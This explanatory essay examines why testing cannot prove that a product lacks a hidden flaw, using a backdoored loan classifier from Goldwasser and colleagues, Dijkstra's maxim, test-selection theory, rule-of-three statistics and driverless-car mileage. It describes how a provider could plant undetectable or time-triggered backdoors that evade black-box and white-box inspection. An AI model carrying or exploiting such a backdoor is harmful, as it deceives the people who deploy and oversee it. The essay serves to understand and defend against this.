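# Why testing cannot show that a product has no hidden flaw, and which AI safety properties share the problem

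## What is the difference between showing that a product works and showing that it has no hidden flaw?

Testing a product means running it on chosen cases and comparing the results with what the buyer ordered. This works well for many questions. A test drive shows that a car starts and brakes, and a few hundred sample sentences show roughly how good a translation program is. Testing is much worse at showing whether a product contains a flaw that nobody has seen yet, perhaps one that the maker put there on purpose. Philosophers of science, computer scientists and economists have each studied part of this problem, which now matters in practice to anyone who relies on a machine learning model that someone else trained.

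*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a bank that wants a loan classifier, a program that approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount. Training one takes computing power and expertise, so the bank hires an outside provider, which the paper calls Snoogle. When the classifier arrives, the bank can check its accuracy by running it on held-out data, which are applications the bank kept back from training, and counting the mistakes. The check takes little effort, and Snoogle would find it hard to lie about the result.

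Now suppose Snoogle is dishonest and has designed the classifier so that any application can be altered very slightly to guarantee approval. Snoogle can then sell what Goldwasser and colleagues call a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers for a fee which few digits to change. Someone who wants $20,000 might be told to ask for $20,013.57. The bank's held-out applications contain almost none with such changes, so the accuracy score is as high as it would be without the flaw.

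Accuracy is an average over the applications that reach the bank. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of those applications. The classifier's error rate is the probability that it gets an application drawn from $P$ wrong, and a modest sample gives a decent estimate of it. A handful of very rare applications barely changes this rate, however the classifier handles them. But the bank also wants to know that no applicant can buy an approval, and a single exception, however rare, makes that false.

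### Existence claims and universal claims

An existence claim states that at least one case of some kind exists, so one example proves it. For instance, a single approved application proves the claim "This classifier can approve a loan." A universal claim covers every case in some set, called its domain. One counterexample refutes it, but testing can prove it only by covering every case in the domain.

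Write $D$ for the domain and $F(x)$ for "the product fails on input $x$". The claim that the product has no hidden flaw is then

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } D,\ \text{not } F(x),$$

and its denial is

$$\text{there is an } x \text{ in } D \text{ such that } F(x).$$

A product either has a hidden flaw or has none, but the two claims require different evidence. One bad input proves that a flaw exists, while proving that there is none requires showing that no input in $D$ is bad. A property can be called an absence-of-flaw property if a product has it only when the product contains no failure of a certain kind. The standard example is "contains no backdoor."

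The bank has to define failure carefully, because any classifier has a borderline, and even one with no hidden flaw may refuse a loan of $20,000 and approve one of $19,990 to the same person. The bank wants to exclude approvals that result from a trivial change and that its own lending rules would not support. So the $x$ in the formula is a pair, an application together with a slightly altered version of it, and the product fails on the pair if the alteration leads to an approval that the applicant does not merit. The claim keeps its form but has a larger domain, because it now covers each application paired with every small variation of it.

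Much of what buyers mean by "it works" is easier to show than the absence of hidden flaws. They want to know either that the product can do something, which one demonstration proves, or how often it succeeds, which a sample can estimate.

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on the same asymmetry. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argues that universal statements can never be derived from singular ones (reports of particular observations), but singular ones can contradict them. However many white swans people have seen, it does not follow that all swans are white. But if a theory implies that this swan is white, and this swan is black, then the theory is false, by the deduction logicians call *modus tollens*. A theory that passes its tests has therefore only survived for the time being. Popper concedes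 that a determined defender can always escape a refutation by adding an assumption or adjusting a definition after the fact, and he answers with a rule of method that forbids such escapes. This objection matters for contracts too. Snoogle, confronted with the $20,013.57 application, might reply that nobody normally asks for such a sum and that its promises never covered it. To block that reply, the bank has to fix the domain and the meaning of "failure" before the testing starts.

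### Negative claims that are easy to prove

People often sum up the difficulty with the slogan "you can't prove a negative". Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, uses it to explain why nobody can prove that a technology does no harm, and compares this to proving that there are no black swans. The philosopher Steven Hales (2005), in *You Can Prove a Negative*, rejects the slogan and argues that one can prove a negative to the same extent as anything else.

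Hales is right that you can prove a negative. "No chair in this room is broken" is a negative claim, and you can settle it by trying each chair. Whether a claim is negative also depends partly on wording, since "every chair in this room is sound" means the same thing without a "no". And some negative claims assert that something exists, so one example proves them, as one broken chair proves "not every chair here is sound".

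Standage's conclusion about technology still holds, though for a different reason. He points out that someone can look for harm in every way they can think of, find none, and still not know whether there is any. A search for chairs in a room can settle the question because the searcher can check the whole room, but no one can check every way a new technology might cause harm.

It is easy to prove that the room has no broken chair because the room is small, everything in it is within reach, and sitting on a chair shows whether it is broken. If any one of these conditions were missing, the claim would be hard to prove.

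The obvious obstacle for the bank is the number of possible loan applications. That number is finite, because a form has a limited number of boxes and each box takes a limited number of values. In principle, the bank could try every form, and a clean result would prove the universal claim. Popper's swans cannot all be checked, because the theory covers every swan at every time and place and their number is not fixed. But suppose the form allows 80 different ages, incomes in whole dollars up to a million, and loan amounts in cents up to a million dollars. Even without names and addresses, that makes about $8 \times 10^{15}$ possible forms. A computer that tried a million every second would need about 250 years, and testing pairs of forms would add to that. In practice, the bank is not much better off than someone testing the theory about swans.

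Some cases are beyond the tester's reach. If the classifier runs inside a larger program that can read the clock, the maker could write that program to behave well until a certain date next year. No test run this year with the true date would cover what the program does after that date. The bank can set the clock forward, but only if it thinks to do so, and there may be other circumstances that it has not thought of and cannot reproduce in its test room.

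Testers can also miss a failure because it does not show. A chair with a crack inside the frame can hold a tester's weight and look sound. On the day of approval, a wrongly approved loan looks the same as a rightly approved one, because the screen reads "approve" in both cases. The bank could come across one of Snoogle's doctored applications during a test and record it as a pass.

### The terms, applied to the bank

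The *domain* of a claim is the set of inputs or situations it covers. The bank can ask about the applications its customers ordinarily send in, or about every application the software will accept. Snoogle's service relies on applications that the software accepts but customers don't ordinarily send, so a promise about ordinary applications would be of little use against it.

The *test distribution* is the set of probabilities with which a tester draws inputs from the domain. When the bank tests on held-out applications, round sums are common and $20,013.57 almost never appears. Suppose that one honest application in ten million contains, by chance, the pattern that triggers the hidden behaviour. A test set of 10,000 applications then has about one chance in a thousand of including such an application, and the hidden behaviour can change the classifier's true error rate by at most one ten-millionth.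 As Goldwasser and colleagues observe, the inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must make up a vanishing share of the ordinary data, because otherwise the change in accuracy would make it detectable. Snoogle's paying customers, however, put the pattern in their applications deliberately.

A *test oracle* is whatever tells the tester whether an output is right or wrong. Held-out applications come with one, because each carries a recorded correct answer. An application that the tester has just invented has no record behind it, and somebody at the bank must work out what the classifier should have done. That is slow work, and it limits how far the bank can stray from its old files even when it has computing time to spare. (The phrase "oracle access" in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper is unrelated. It means permission to submit inputs and see the outputs.)

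A tester who only submits applications and reads the decisions is running a *black-box test*. *White-box inspection* means examining the inside of the product, which is the source code for ordinary software and mainly the weights, the numbers adjusted by training, for a neural network. The bank can run black-box tests on any classifier it can use, but to inspect the weights it needs Snoogle to hand over the model and some idea of what a suspicious weight would look like. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, neither method is sure to expose a backdoor. For certain kinds of model, this is true even when the inspector has the complete description of the network and its training data.

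A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a product and can set off at will, and the *trigger* is the input or circumstance that sets it off. In the simplest design, the trigger is one fixed pattern, such as a loan amount ending in 13.57. Goldwasser and colleagues define a more flexible backdoor, which consists of two procedures. The first trains the classifier and produces a secret "backdoor key". The second takes the key and any application, and returns a nearly identical application on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. Snoogle works out a new alteration for each customer, so there is no single pattern for a clerk to notice or for customers to share. Snoogle could also sell this service to any refused applicant.

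### What a maker gains by supplying what nobody can check

A bank that can measure accuracy but not the absence of backdoors will tend to write accuracy into the contract and pay for that. Economists call products with this sort of problem credence goods. Phillip Nelson had earlier sorted goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it and has to take partly on trust.

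Later work uses the term in two ways. In one, the buyer does not know what he needs, like a patient who cannot tell whether an operation was necessary. In the other, the buyer knows what he wants but would find it expensive to check whether he got it, even after the purchase. The loan classifier belongs in the second group, because the bank knows that it wants no backdoor.

Most of the formal work concerns the first kind of case, but the incentives carry over. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a garage. If the customer cannot see which repair the garage performs and pays only when the car runs again, the profitable fraud is to do a minor repair and bill for a major one. If the customer asks for the replaced parts, the garage instead does major repairs that the car did not need. In each case the garage cheats on whatever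 the customer still cannot check. In the paper's model, competition keeps experts honest only under several conditions, one of which is that the customer can verify what the expert did or is protected by a liability rule against getting too little. The bank has little of either protection. It cannot verify that a backdoor is absent, and liability applies only once a failure comes to light, whereas a fraudulent loan that goes bad looks much like any other bad loan.

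Suppose that guarding against hidden flaws costs the maker $k$, that a flaw would come to light with probability $q$, and that the maker would then lose $L$ in damages and reputation. If the precautions work, a maker who cares only about profit takes them when $k < qL$. When $q$ is close to zero, $L$ must be far larger than $k$ to justify them. A maker who plans to sell profile-cleaning would also lose that income by taking precautions, so the income adds to $k$.

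Some evidence suggests that sellers treat buyers according to what the buyers can judge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The figure does not prove fraud, because doctors may like surgery less than other people do. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model a market where two suppliers compete and customers can pay for a second opinion, and they find no equilibrium free of fraud. This theoretical result is bleaker than that of the 2006 model. Both works are about services the customer did not need, which differ from a defect hidden in a classifier, and they support the incentive argument more than any estimate of how common such defects are.

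Many providers are presumably honest, and some would pay for the precautions themselves. But they cannot use the test to show the bank that they took them, because a careful provider's classifier gets the same score on the held-out applications as a careless provider's. The careless provider has also saved $k$, so it can offer the bank a lower price.

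## Is it true that testing can never show the absence of bugs?

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" Programmers often quote this as a law, but taken literally it is false, because some programs accept so few inputs that a tester can try them all. Dijkstra's argument for it supports a narrower claim, which holds up much better.

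### The remark in Rome and the multiplier

In the last week of October 1969, about sixty people met near Rome for a NATO conference on software engineering. The conference report, *Software Engineering Techniques* (edited by Buxton and Randell, 1970), records a participant named Hopkins saying that IBM's operating system OS/360 had about 1,000 errors in each release. In the discussion of correctness, Hoare suggested using tests as the starting cases of a mathematical proof that would extend the result to all other data. Perlis thought that a number of well-chosen test cases would "exhaust the testing problem", and that the real work was finding them. Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

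The longer wording appears in the working paper Dijkstra brought to Rome and in the *Notes*, whose title page is dated August 1969, so he may well have written the line before he said it. Lawrence Paulson (1995), replying on a mailing list, traced the line to page 6 of *Structured Programming* (1972), which reprinted the *Notes*. He also recalled that Dijkstra later objected to the word "bugs" because it makes errors sound less serious.

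In the *Notes* the maxim is a corollary to an argument about hardware. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each integer can take $2^{27}$ values, about 134 million, so the number of possible pairs is

$$2^{27} \times 2^{27} = 2^{54} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{16}.$$

One multiplication took "some tens of microseconds", and Dijkstra put the time to try every pair at more than 10,000 years. The arithmetic is right. At 20 microseconds each, the multiplications take $3.6 \times 10^{11}$ seconds, or about 11,400 years. Dijkstra's lecture *On the reliability of programs* gives 30,000 years for the same example, because there he assumes $2^{14}$ multiplications a second, which makes $2^{40}$ seconds in all. (That is nearer 35,000 years, but he was rounding.)

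If the machine did nothing but multiply for ten years at that speed, it would cover only about 0.03% of the pairs. Dijkstra argues that the others still matter because nobody knows in advance which pairs will come up. Programmers also reason about "the product" of two numbers without asking which numbers they are, and this is safe only if the circuit gets every product right.

A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can try only a tiny fraction of the pairs, and may miss entire classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that such a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to look at its structure. So when he first argued for the maxim, he was talking about black-box tests of things with too many inputs to try them all.

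### Domains small enough to exhaust

Whether a function has too many inputs to test depends on the computer's speed. At a billion multiplications a second, Dijkstra's $2^{54}$ pairs would take 208 days, and a thousand such processors would finish in five hours. A function of one 32-bit number has only $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, which would take about seven minutes at ten million tests a second. If every answer is right, testing has shown that the function has no bugs on that domain. Brucker, in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, concedes that a complete test of this kind would give as much confidence as a formal proof.

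But each additional input bit doubles the number of tests needed. A function of two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ input pairs, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and running a billion tests a second would take about $10^{22}$ years to cover them. A computer a million times faster would still need $10^{16}$ years, far longer than the age of the universe.

A tester can also make the domain smaller by promising only that the program works on fewer inputs. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, gives the example of a program that must work for any date within 10,000 years of today. A tester can try all of those dates, about 7.3 million. Wayne adds that this may not be enough for security, because an input that no normal user would enter can still make the program overflow its memory. The bank has the same problem if it tests only the applications that honest customers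 send.

Even an exhaustive test relies on the assumption that the answer depends only on the input. A program that counts how often it has run could answer all 4.3 billion inputs correctly and then fail on the next one. Its true domain includes its history as well as the number typed in, and a tester who knows nothing about the program's internals can't tell how large that domain is. Physical circuits also wear out, as Dijkstra mentions in passing.

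### How a few tests can settle every case

Dijkstra himself had claimed an exhaustive test a year before the Rome conference. *The structure of the THE-multiprogramming system* (1968) describes an operating system that he and a small group built in Eindhoven, with a design that "admits exhaustive testing". They built the system in layers and tested every relevant case in each layer before adding the next. They did not try every program that a user might run on it.

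The lowest layer divided up processor time and handled interruptions from the clock. Once it worked, the layers above could ignore the clock. Dijkstra writes that if the clock and the storage drum could have interrupted the same code in any order, the number of relevant cases would have exploded. He admits that it took a major intellectual effort to be sure that none had been overlooked. He also promised a flawless system before testing was complete, so the paper is better evidence for the method than for the result.

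The general method Dijkstra describes in *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge* is to study the inside of a mechanism until one is convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well".

Polynomials give a clean example. Suppose a program should compute $f(x) = 3x^2 + 2x + 1$ exactly for every whole number $x$. The tester has seen enough of the program to know that it computes some polynomial of degree at most 2, so its output is $p(x) = ax^2 + bx + c$, but does not know the coefficients. The tester tries 0, 1 and 2, for which the right answers are 1, 6 and 17. If the program returns these, then

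$$c = 1, \qquad a + b + c = 6, \qquad 4a + 2b + c = 17.$$

Substituting $c = 1$ leaves $a + b = 5$ and $4a + 2b = 16$, and the only solution is $a = 3$, $b = 2$. So $p$ and $f$ are the same polynomial, and three tests have proved the program correct on infinitely many inputs.

The same argument works for any degree. If two polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at $d+1$ different points, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ that is zero at those points. A polynomial of degree at most $d$ can be zero at no more than $d$ points unless it is zero everywhere. So the difference is zero everywhere, and the two polynomials are equal.

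If we add a line that makes the program return 0 when $x$ is 1,000,003, it still gives 1, 6 and 17 on the three tests but is wrong on that one input. The program no longer computes a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Such a line is unlikely to appear by accident, but someone could easily write it on purpose.

Allowing for this one exception requires surprisingly many more tests. If testers know only that the polynomial has degree at most 3, they need four tests instead of three. But if they know that the program computes a quadratic except perhaps at one input, they have to try every input, because the exception could be at any one they skip.

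Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, calls assumptions of this sort hypotheses. They express the gap between passing the tests and being correct, and the number of tests needed depends on how strong they are. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, relies on a different hypothesis. A finite-state machine is a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves from one state to another with each input.

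Suppose an electronic lock has two buttons and its design has five states. The tester can reset the lock and knows that the one the factory built also has at most five states. By a standard theorem about such machines, if the lock ever behaves differently from the design, it does so on some sequence of at most $5 + 5 - 1 = 9$ presses. The tester can therefore check whether the lock matches the design by trying all $2^9 = 512$ sequences of nine presses. If the lock might have 25 states, perhaps because the maker added 20 to recognise a secret code, the limit rises to 29 presses and the number of sequences to about 537 million. Some methods require fewer sequences, but they also require a known limit on the number of states.

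### When is a finite set of tests conclusive?

Perlis had said in Rome that the right test cases would be enough. Six years later, in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) worked out what would make test cases the right ones. They complained that people knew less about testing programs than about proving them correct, even though they tested more often. Bouge (1985) used that passage as the epigraph to *A contribution to the theory of program testing*.

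Their theory is about test criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a set of tests is adequate. "Run every line of the program at least once" is one. A criterion is *reliable* for a program if the test sets that meet it either all pass or all fail. It is *valid* if, whenever the program has a bug, at least one test set that meets the criterion exposes a bug.

Goodenough and Gerhart proved that a program is correct if it passes a test set that meets a reliable and valid criterion. If the program had a bug, it would fail some test set that meets the criterion, because the criterion is valid. It would then fail every such test set, because the criterion is reliable. But it passed one, so it has no bug.

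A program that should double a whole number but squares it instead shows how the definitions work. It gives the right answer for 0 and 2 and a wrong one for every other number. The criterion "test only 0 and 2" is reliable, because every such test set passes, but not valid. "Test any one number" is valid, since 3 would expose the bug, but not reliable, since 2 would not. "Include some number other than 0 and 2" is both, but a tester would have to know where the bug is to think of it. Goodenough and Gerhart also warn that running every statement or every path through a program is usually not enough. This program has one statement and one path, and a single test with the number 2 covers both and passes despite the bug.

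In a later survey, Zhu, Hall and May note that the two properties are not independent, a point they take from Weyuker and Ostrand. If a criterion is not valid, the program has a bug that no permitted test set exposes, so every permitted test set passes and the criterion is reliable. If the program is correct, every criterion is both reliable and valid. So a tester can't establish the two properties without knowing a good deal about the program, and that knowledge often amounts to most of a proof. Goodenough and Gerhart say that the practical use of their theorem depends on being able to show that a test is reliable. Perlis was right that conclusive test sets exist, but a tester usually has no way to recognise one.

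Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no procedure a computer could carry out to the end produces a reliable test set for every program. He calls a test set reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect, which is a simpler definition than the one above. Every program does have a small reliable test set, because if the program fails on some input, that input alone is enough, and if it never fails, any test set will do.

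One proof that no procedure can supply a finite, reliable test set for every program uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Take any program $Q$, and write a second program $R$ that accepts a number $n$, runs $Q$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $Q$ has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. If $R$ is supposed to return 0 for every $n$, then it is correct exactly when $Q$ never stops. A procedure that supplied a finite, reliable test set for $R$ would let us decide whether $Q$ stops by running those tests and looking for a 1. No procedure can decide this for every $Q$, so no procedure can supply the tests for every $R$.

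The proof holds even if the procedure can read all of $R$'s source code, so access to the code does not remove the difficulty in general. The proof does require $n$ to be unlimited. On a finite domain, trying every input is a reliable procedure for any program that always gives an answer, although it may take $10^{22}$ years. Howden's theorem also does not rule out procedures that work on restricted classes of program, such as quadratics or locks with at most five states.

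### Programs whose answers nobody can check

The discussion so far has assumed that the tester can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) considers programs where the tester cannot, either because there is no test oracle or because using one would take an impractical amount of work. Some of these programs were written to find an answer nobody knows, such as a simulation of something no one has measured. Others produce more output than anyone can read.

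A computer processing a billion forms a second could run the bank's classifier on all $8 \times 10^{15}$ possible loan applications in about three months. But a clerk who needed one minute to decide whether each answer was right would take 15 billion years to check them all.

Testers can catch some errors without a full oracle. They can compare the program's outputs with those of a second version written by someone else, although both versions may contain the same mistake. Weyuker also observes that testers can often recognize a wrong result without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a website about software testing, gives the example of the cosine function, whose value always lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong.

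But this check can't confirm that an answer is right. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. A program that treats 72 as radians returns about −0.97, which is also between −1 and 1. Even if the tester applied the check to every possible input, it would prove only that the outputs stay within that range.

### The maxim in its exact form

Let $D$ be the domain, including anything else that can affect the output, such as the time or the program's history. Let $T$ be the set of cases the tester has tried, and let $K$ be the set of all programs that the product could be, given what the tester knows about its inside. Assuming that the tester can recognise a wrong answer, passing every test in $T$ shows that the product has no bugs on $D$ if and only if

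$$\text{no program in } K \text{ is right on all of } T \text{ and wrong somewhere in } D.$$

When $K$ contains only quadratics, three inputs meet this condition. When the tester knows nothing about the program's internals, $K$ includes, for every untested case, a program that fails only on that case, so $T$ must be all of $D$. Dijkstra's maxim should therefore be that testing can show the absence of bugs only if the tests cover every case or the tester has separate proof that the untested cases must be right when the tested ones are.

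## How much does a long run of clean tests prove?

Most testers can neither try every case nor prove that the untested cases must work. They can still learn something from a long run of clean tests, because a product that failed often would probably have failed by now.

Suppose the product fails each test with probability $p$, independently of the other tests. It then passes $m$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^m$. If $p$ is 1%, the product has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so 100 passes cannot rule out that failure rate. It has only a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row.

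To get a general limit, we look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^m = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/m$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) presented it to doctors, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication cannot rule out a risk of 1%. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 patients. At 30, it gives 10%, close to the exact answer of 9.5%.

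The limit holds at 95% confidence, which means that if the true rate were above it, a clean run this long would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on how likely each possible rate was before testing, so it need not be 95%.

If a program has passed 3 million tests, the rule allows a failure rate of up to one in a million. If people use the program a billion times a day, that is up to 1,000 failures a day, though the real number may be zero. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion clean tests. However large $m$ becomes, $3/m$ stays above zero, so the rule can never establish the universal claim that the program has no failures.

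The rule can also overstate risk, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that combining several such limits compounds the overstatement. Suppose a machine has ten parts, fails if any part fails, and each part has passed 3,000 tests. The rule gives each part an upper limit of one failure in a thousand, and adding these limits gives the machine one in a hundred. But parts with a combined failure rate of one in a hundred would have almost no chance ($e^{-30}$) of passing all those tests. Together, the tests support a limit of one in a thousand for the whole machine.

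### What an unsuccessful search says about a hidden flaw

A buyer worried about a backdoor usually thinks there probably isn't one, and wants to know how much more confident to be after a search finds nothing. The rule of three does not answer this because it leaves out what the buyer believed beforehand.

Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that the flaw exists. Let $d$ be the search's *detection power*, the probability that it finds the flaw if the flaw is there, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. The search can come up empty because the flaw exists and the search missed it, which has probability $q(1-d)$, or because there is no flaw, which has probability $1-q$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the flaw exists after an empty search is

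$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + 1 - q}.$$

If $q$ is 5% and $d$ is 50%, this comes to $0.025 / 0.975$, or about 2.6%. With a detection power of 90% it would be about 0.5%. Absence of evidence is therefore evidence of absence whenever $d$ is above zero, but it may be very weak evidence. The bank's test set had about one chance in a thousand of including an application with the trigger. Even if the bank would have recognised the failure, its clean test lowers a 5% suspicion only to 4.995%.

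Several independent searches can give much stronger evidence than one. Each empty search multiplies the odds of a flaw by $1-d$, where $d$ is the search's detection power. Five such searches with a detection power of 50% cut the odds by a factor of 32, which lowers a 5% probability of a flaw to about 0.16%. But the same scanner run five times may miss the same backdoor each time, and then the last four runs add no evidence.

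The formula is easy to use once someone knows $d$. Testers can estimate $d$ by planting flaws and counting how many the search finds, as researchers have done with language models, but the estimate applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some engineers have to promise failure rates far lower than testing can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that their earlier paper was prompted by requirements that some safety-critical systems have fewer than $10^{-9}$ failures an hour. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), notes that software in the most critical roles usually comes without a rigorous demonstration of its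 dependability.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have at most a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy that just meets this requirement would run for about $10^{10}$ hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

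Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examine two proposed ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it turns up and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input was 98% after testers had removed one bug and less than 0.1% after six. If that trend continued, they would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

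The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers working separately can make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the failures were independent. Testing cannot establish independence at very low failure rates either. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, there would be a 92% chance of observing none in a century of testing.

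The obstacle is less severe for systems that receive few inputs. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that handles one input a day needs only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. They do not think this helps with flight control, where a computer handles ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

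Bayesian reasoning helps very little if the tester starts with no opinion. Suppose every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. After $m$ clean tests, the probability that the next $m$ will also be clean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{2m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,dp} = \frac{m+1}{2m+1},$$

which is just over one half. So a system that has worked for a year has roughly an even chance of working for another year without a failure. Even "no opinion" is ambiguous here. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice, and recommends using whatever the tester actually knows.

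Testers usually know something about a product, such as how carefully its maker worked, but few could turn that knowledge into a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Bishop and co-authors set out in 2011, needs much less. For example, an assessor might state only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most one in ten million. The method then fills in the rest of the prior in whatever way gives the most pessimistic answer.

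Suppose the buyer needs a failure rate of at most one in a million. The worst case puts the probability $\theta$ at exactly one in ten million, because that is the good product most likely to fail a test. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above one in a million, because that is the bad product most likely to pass. After $m$ clean tests, the probability that the product meets the requirement is therefore at least

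$$\frac{\theta\,(1-10^{-7})^m}{\theta\,(1-10^{-7})^m + (1-\theta)(1-10^{-6})^m}.$$

Three assessors who see the same 3 million clean tests can end up with different levels of confidence in the product. One who started at 10% can claim 62%, one who started at 50% can claim 94%, and one who started at 90% can claim 99%.

A 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applies similar reasoning to driverless cars. It argues that judging a car only by the miles it has driven is unrealistic, because nobody would develop one without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. Even so, strong claims remain hard to prove, and how confident anyone can be after safe driving depends heavily on how confident they were beforehand.

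### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety using test miles alone. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet must drive $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

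This is the minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. Stronger claims need far more driving, as the report's figures show:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
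| The rate is below the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, has since accumulated miles by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, across Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports growth of about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, the total would have passed 275 million in July.

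Passing that number does not prove the claim in the first row, because the number applies only if there were no deaths. According to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), federal records include the death of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car. With one death, the 95% limit rises from $3/m$ to about $4.7/m$, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles. With two, it would need about 580 million. The calculation counts deaths regardless of blame, since the human death rate also includes people who died through no fault of the driver.

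The target itself may be too strict. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The national death rate divides deaths by the miles everyone drives, but a company counts every death in a crash that involves one of its cars. A fleet as safe as the average driver would therefore appear to have a death rate above 1.09. Even so, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give separate results for fatal crashes.

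The record on injuries is much stronger, as we would expect from the last column of the table. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, which works out to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

These are the company's own comparisons, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, had similar results. Clubic reports that the study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. It also found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, although the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes a statement by the institute's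 president, David Harkey, warning that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### When the arithmetic applies

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, that the tester picks each kind of case as often as it comes up in use, that the product stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. Waymo's fleet shows how hard it is to meet these conditions outside a laboratory.

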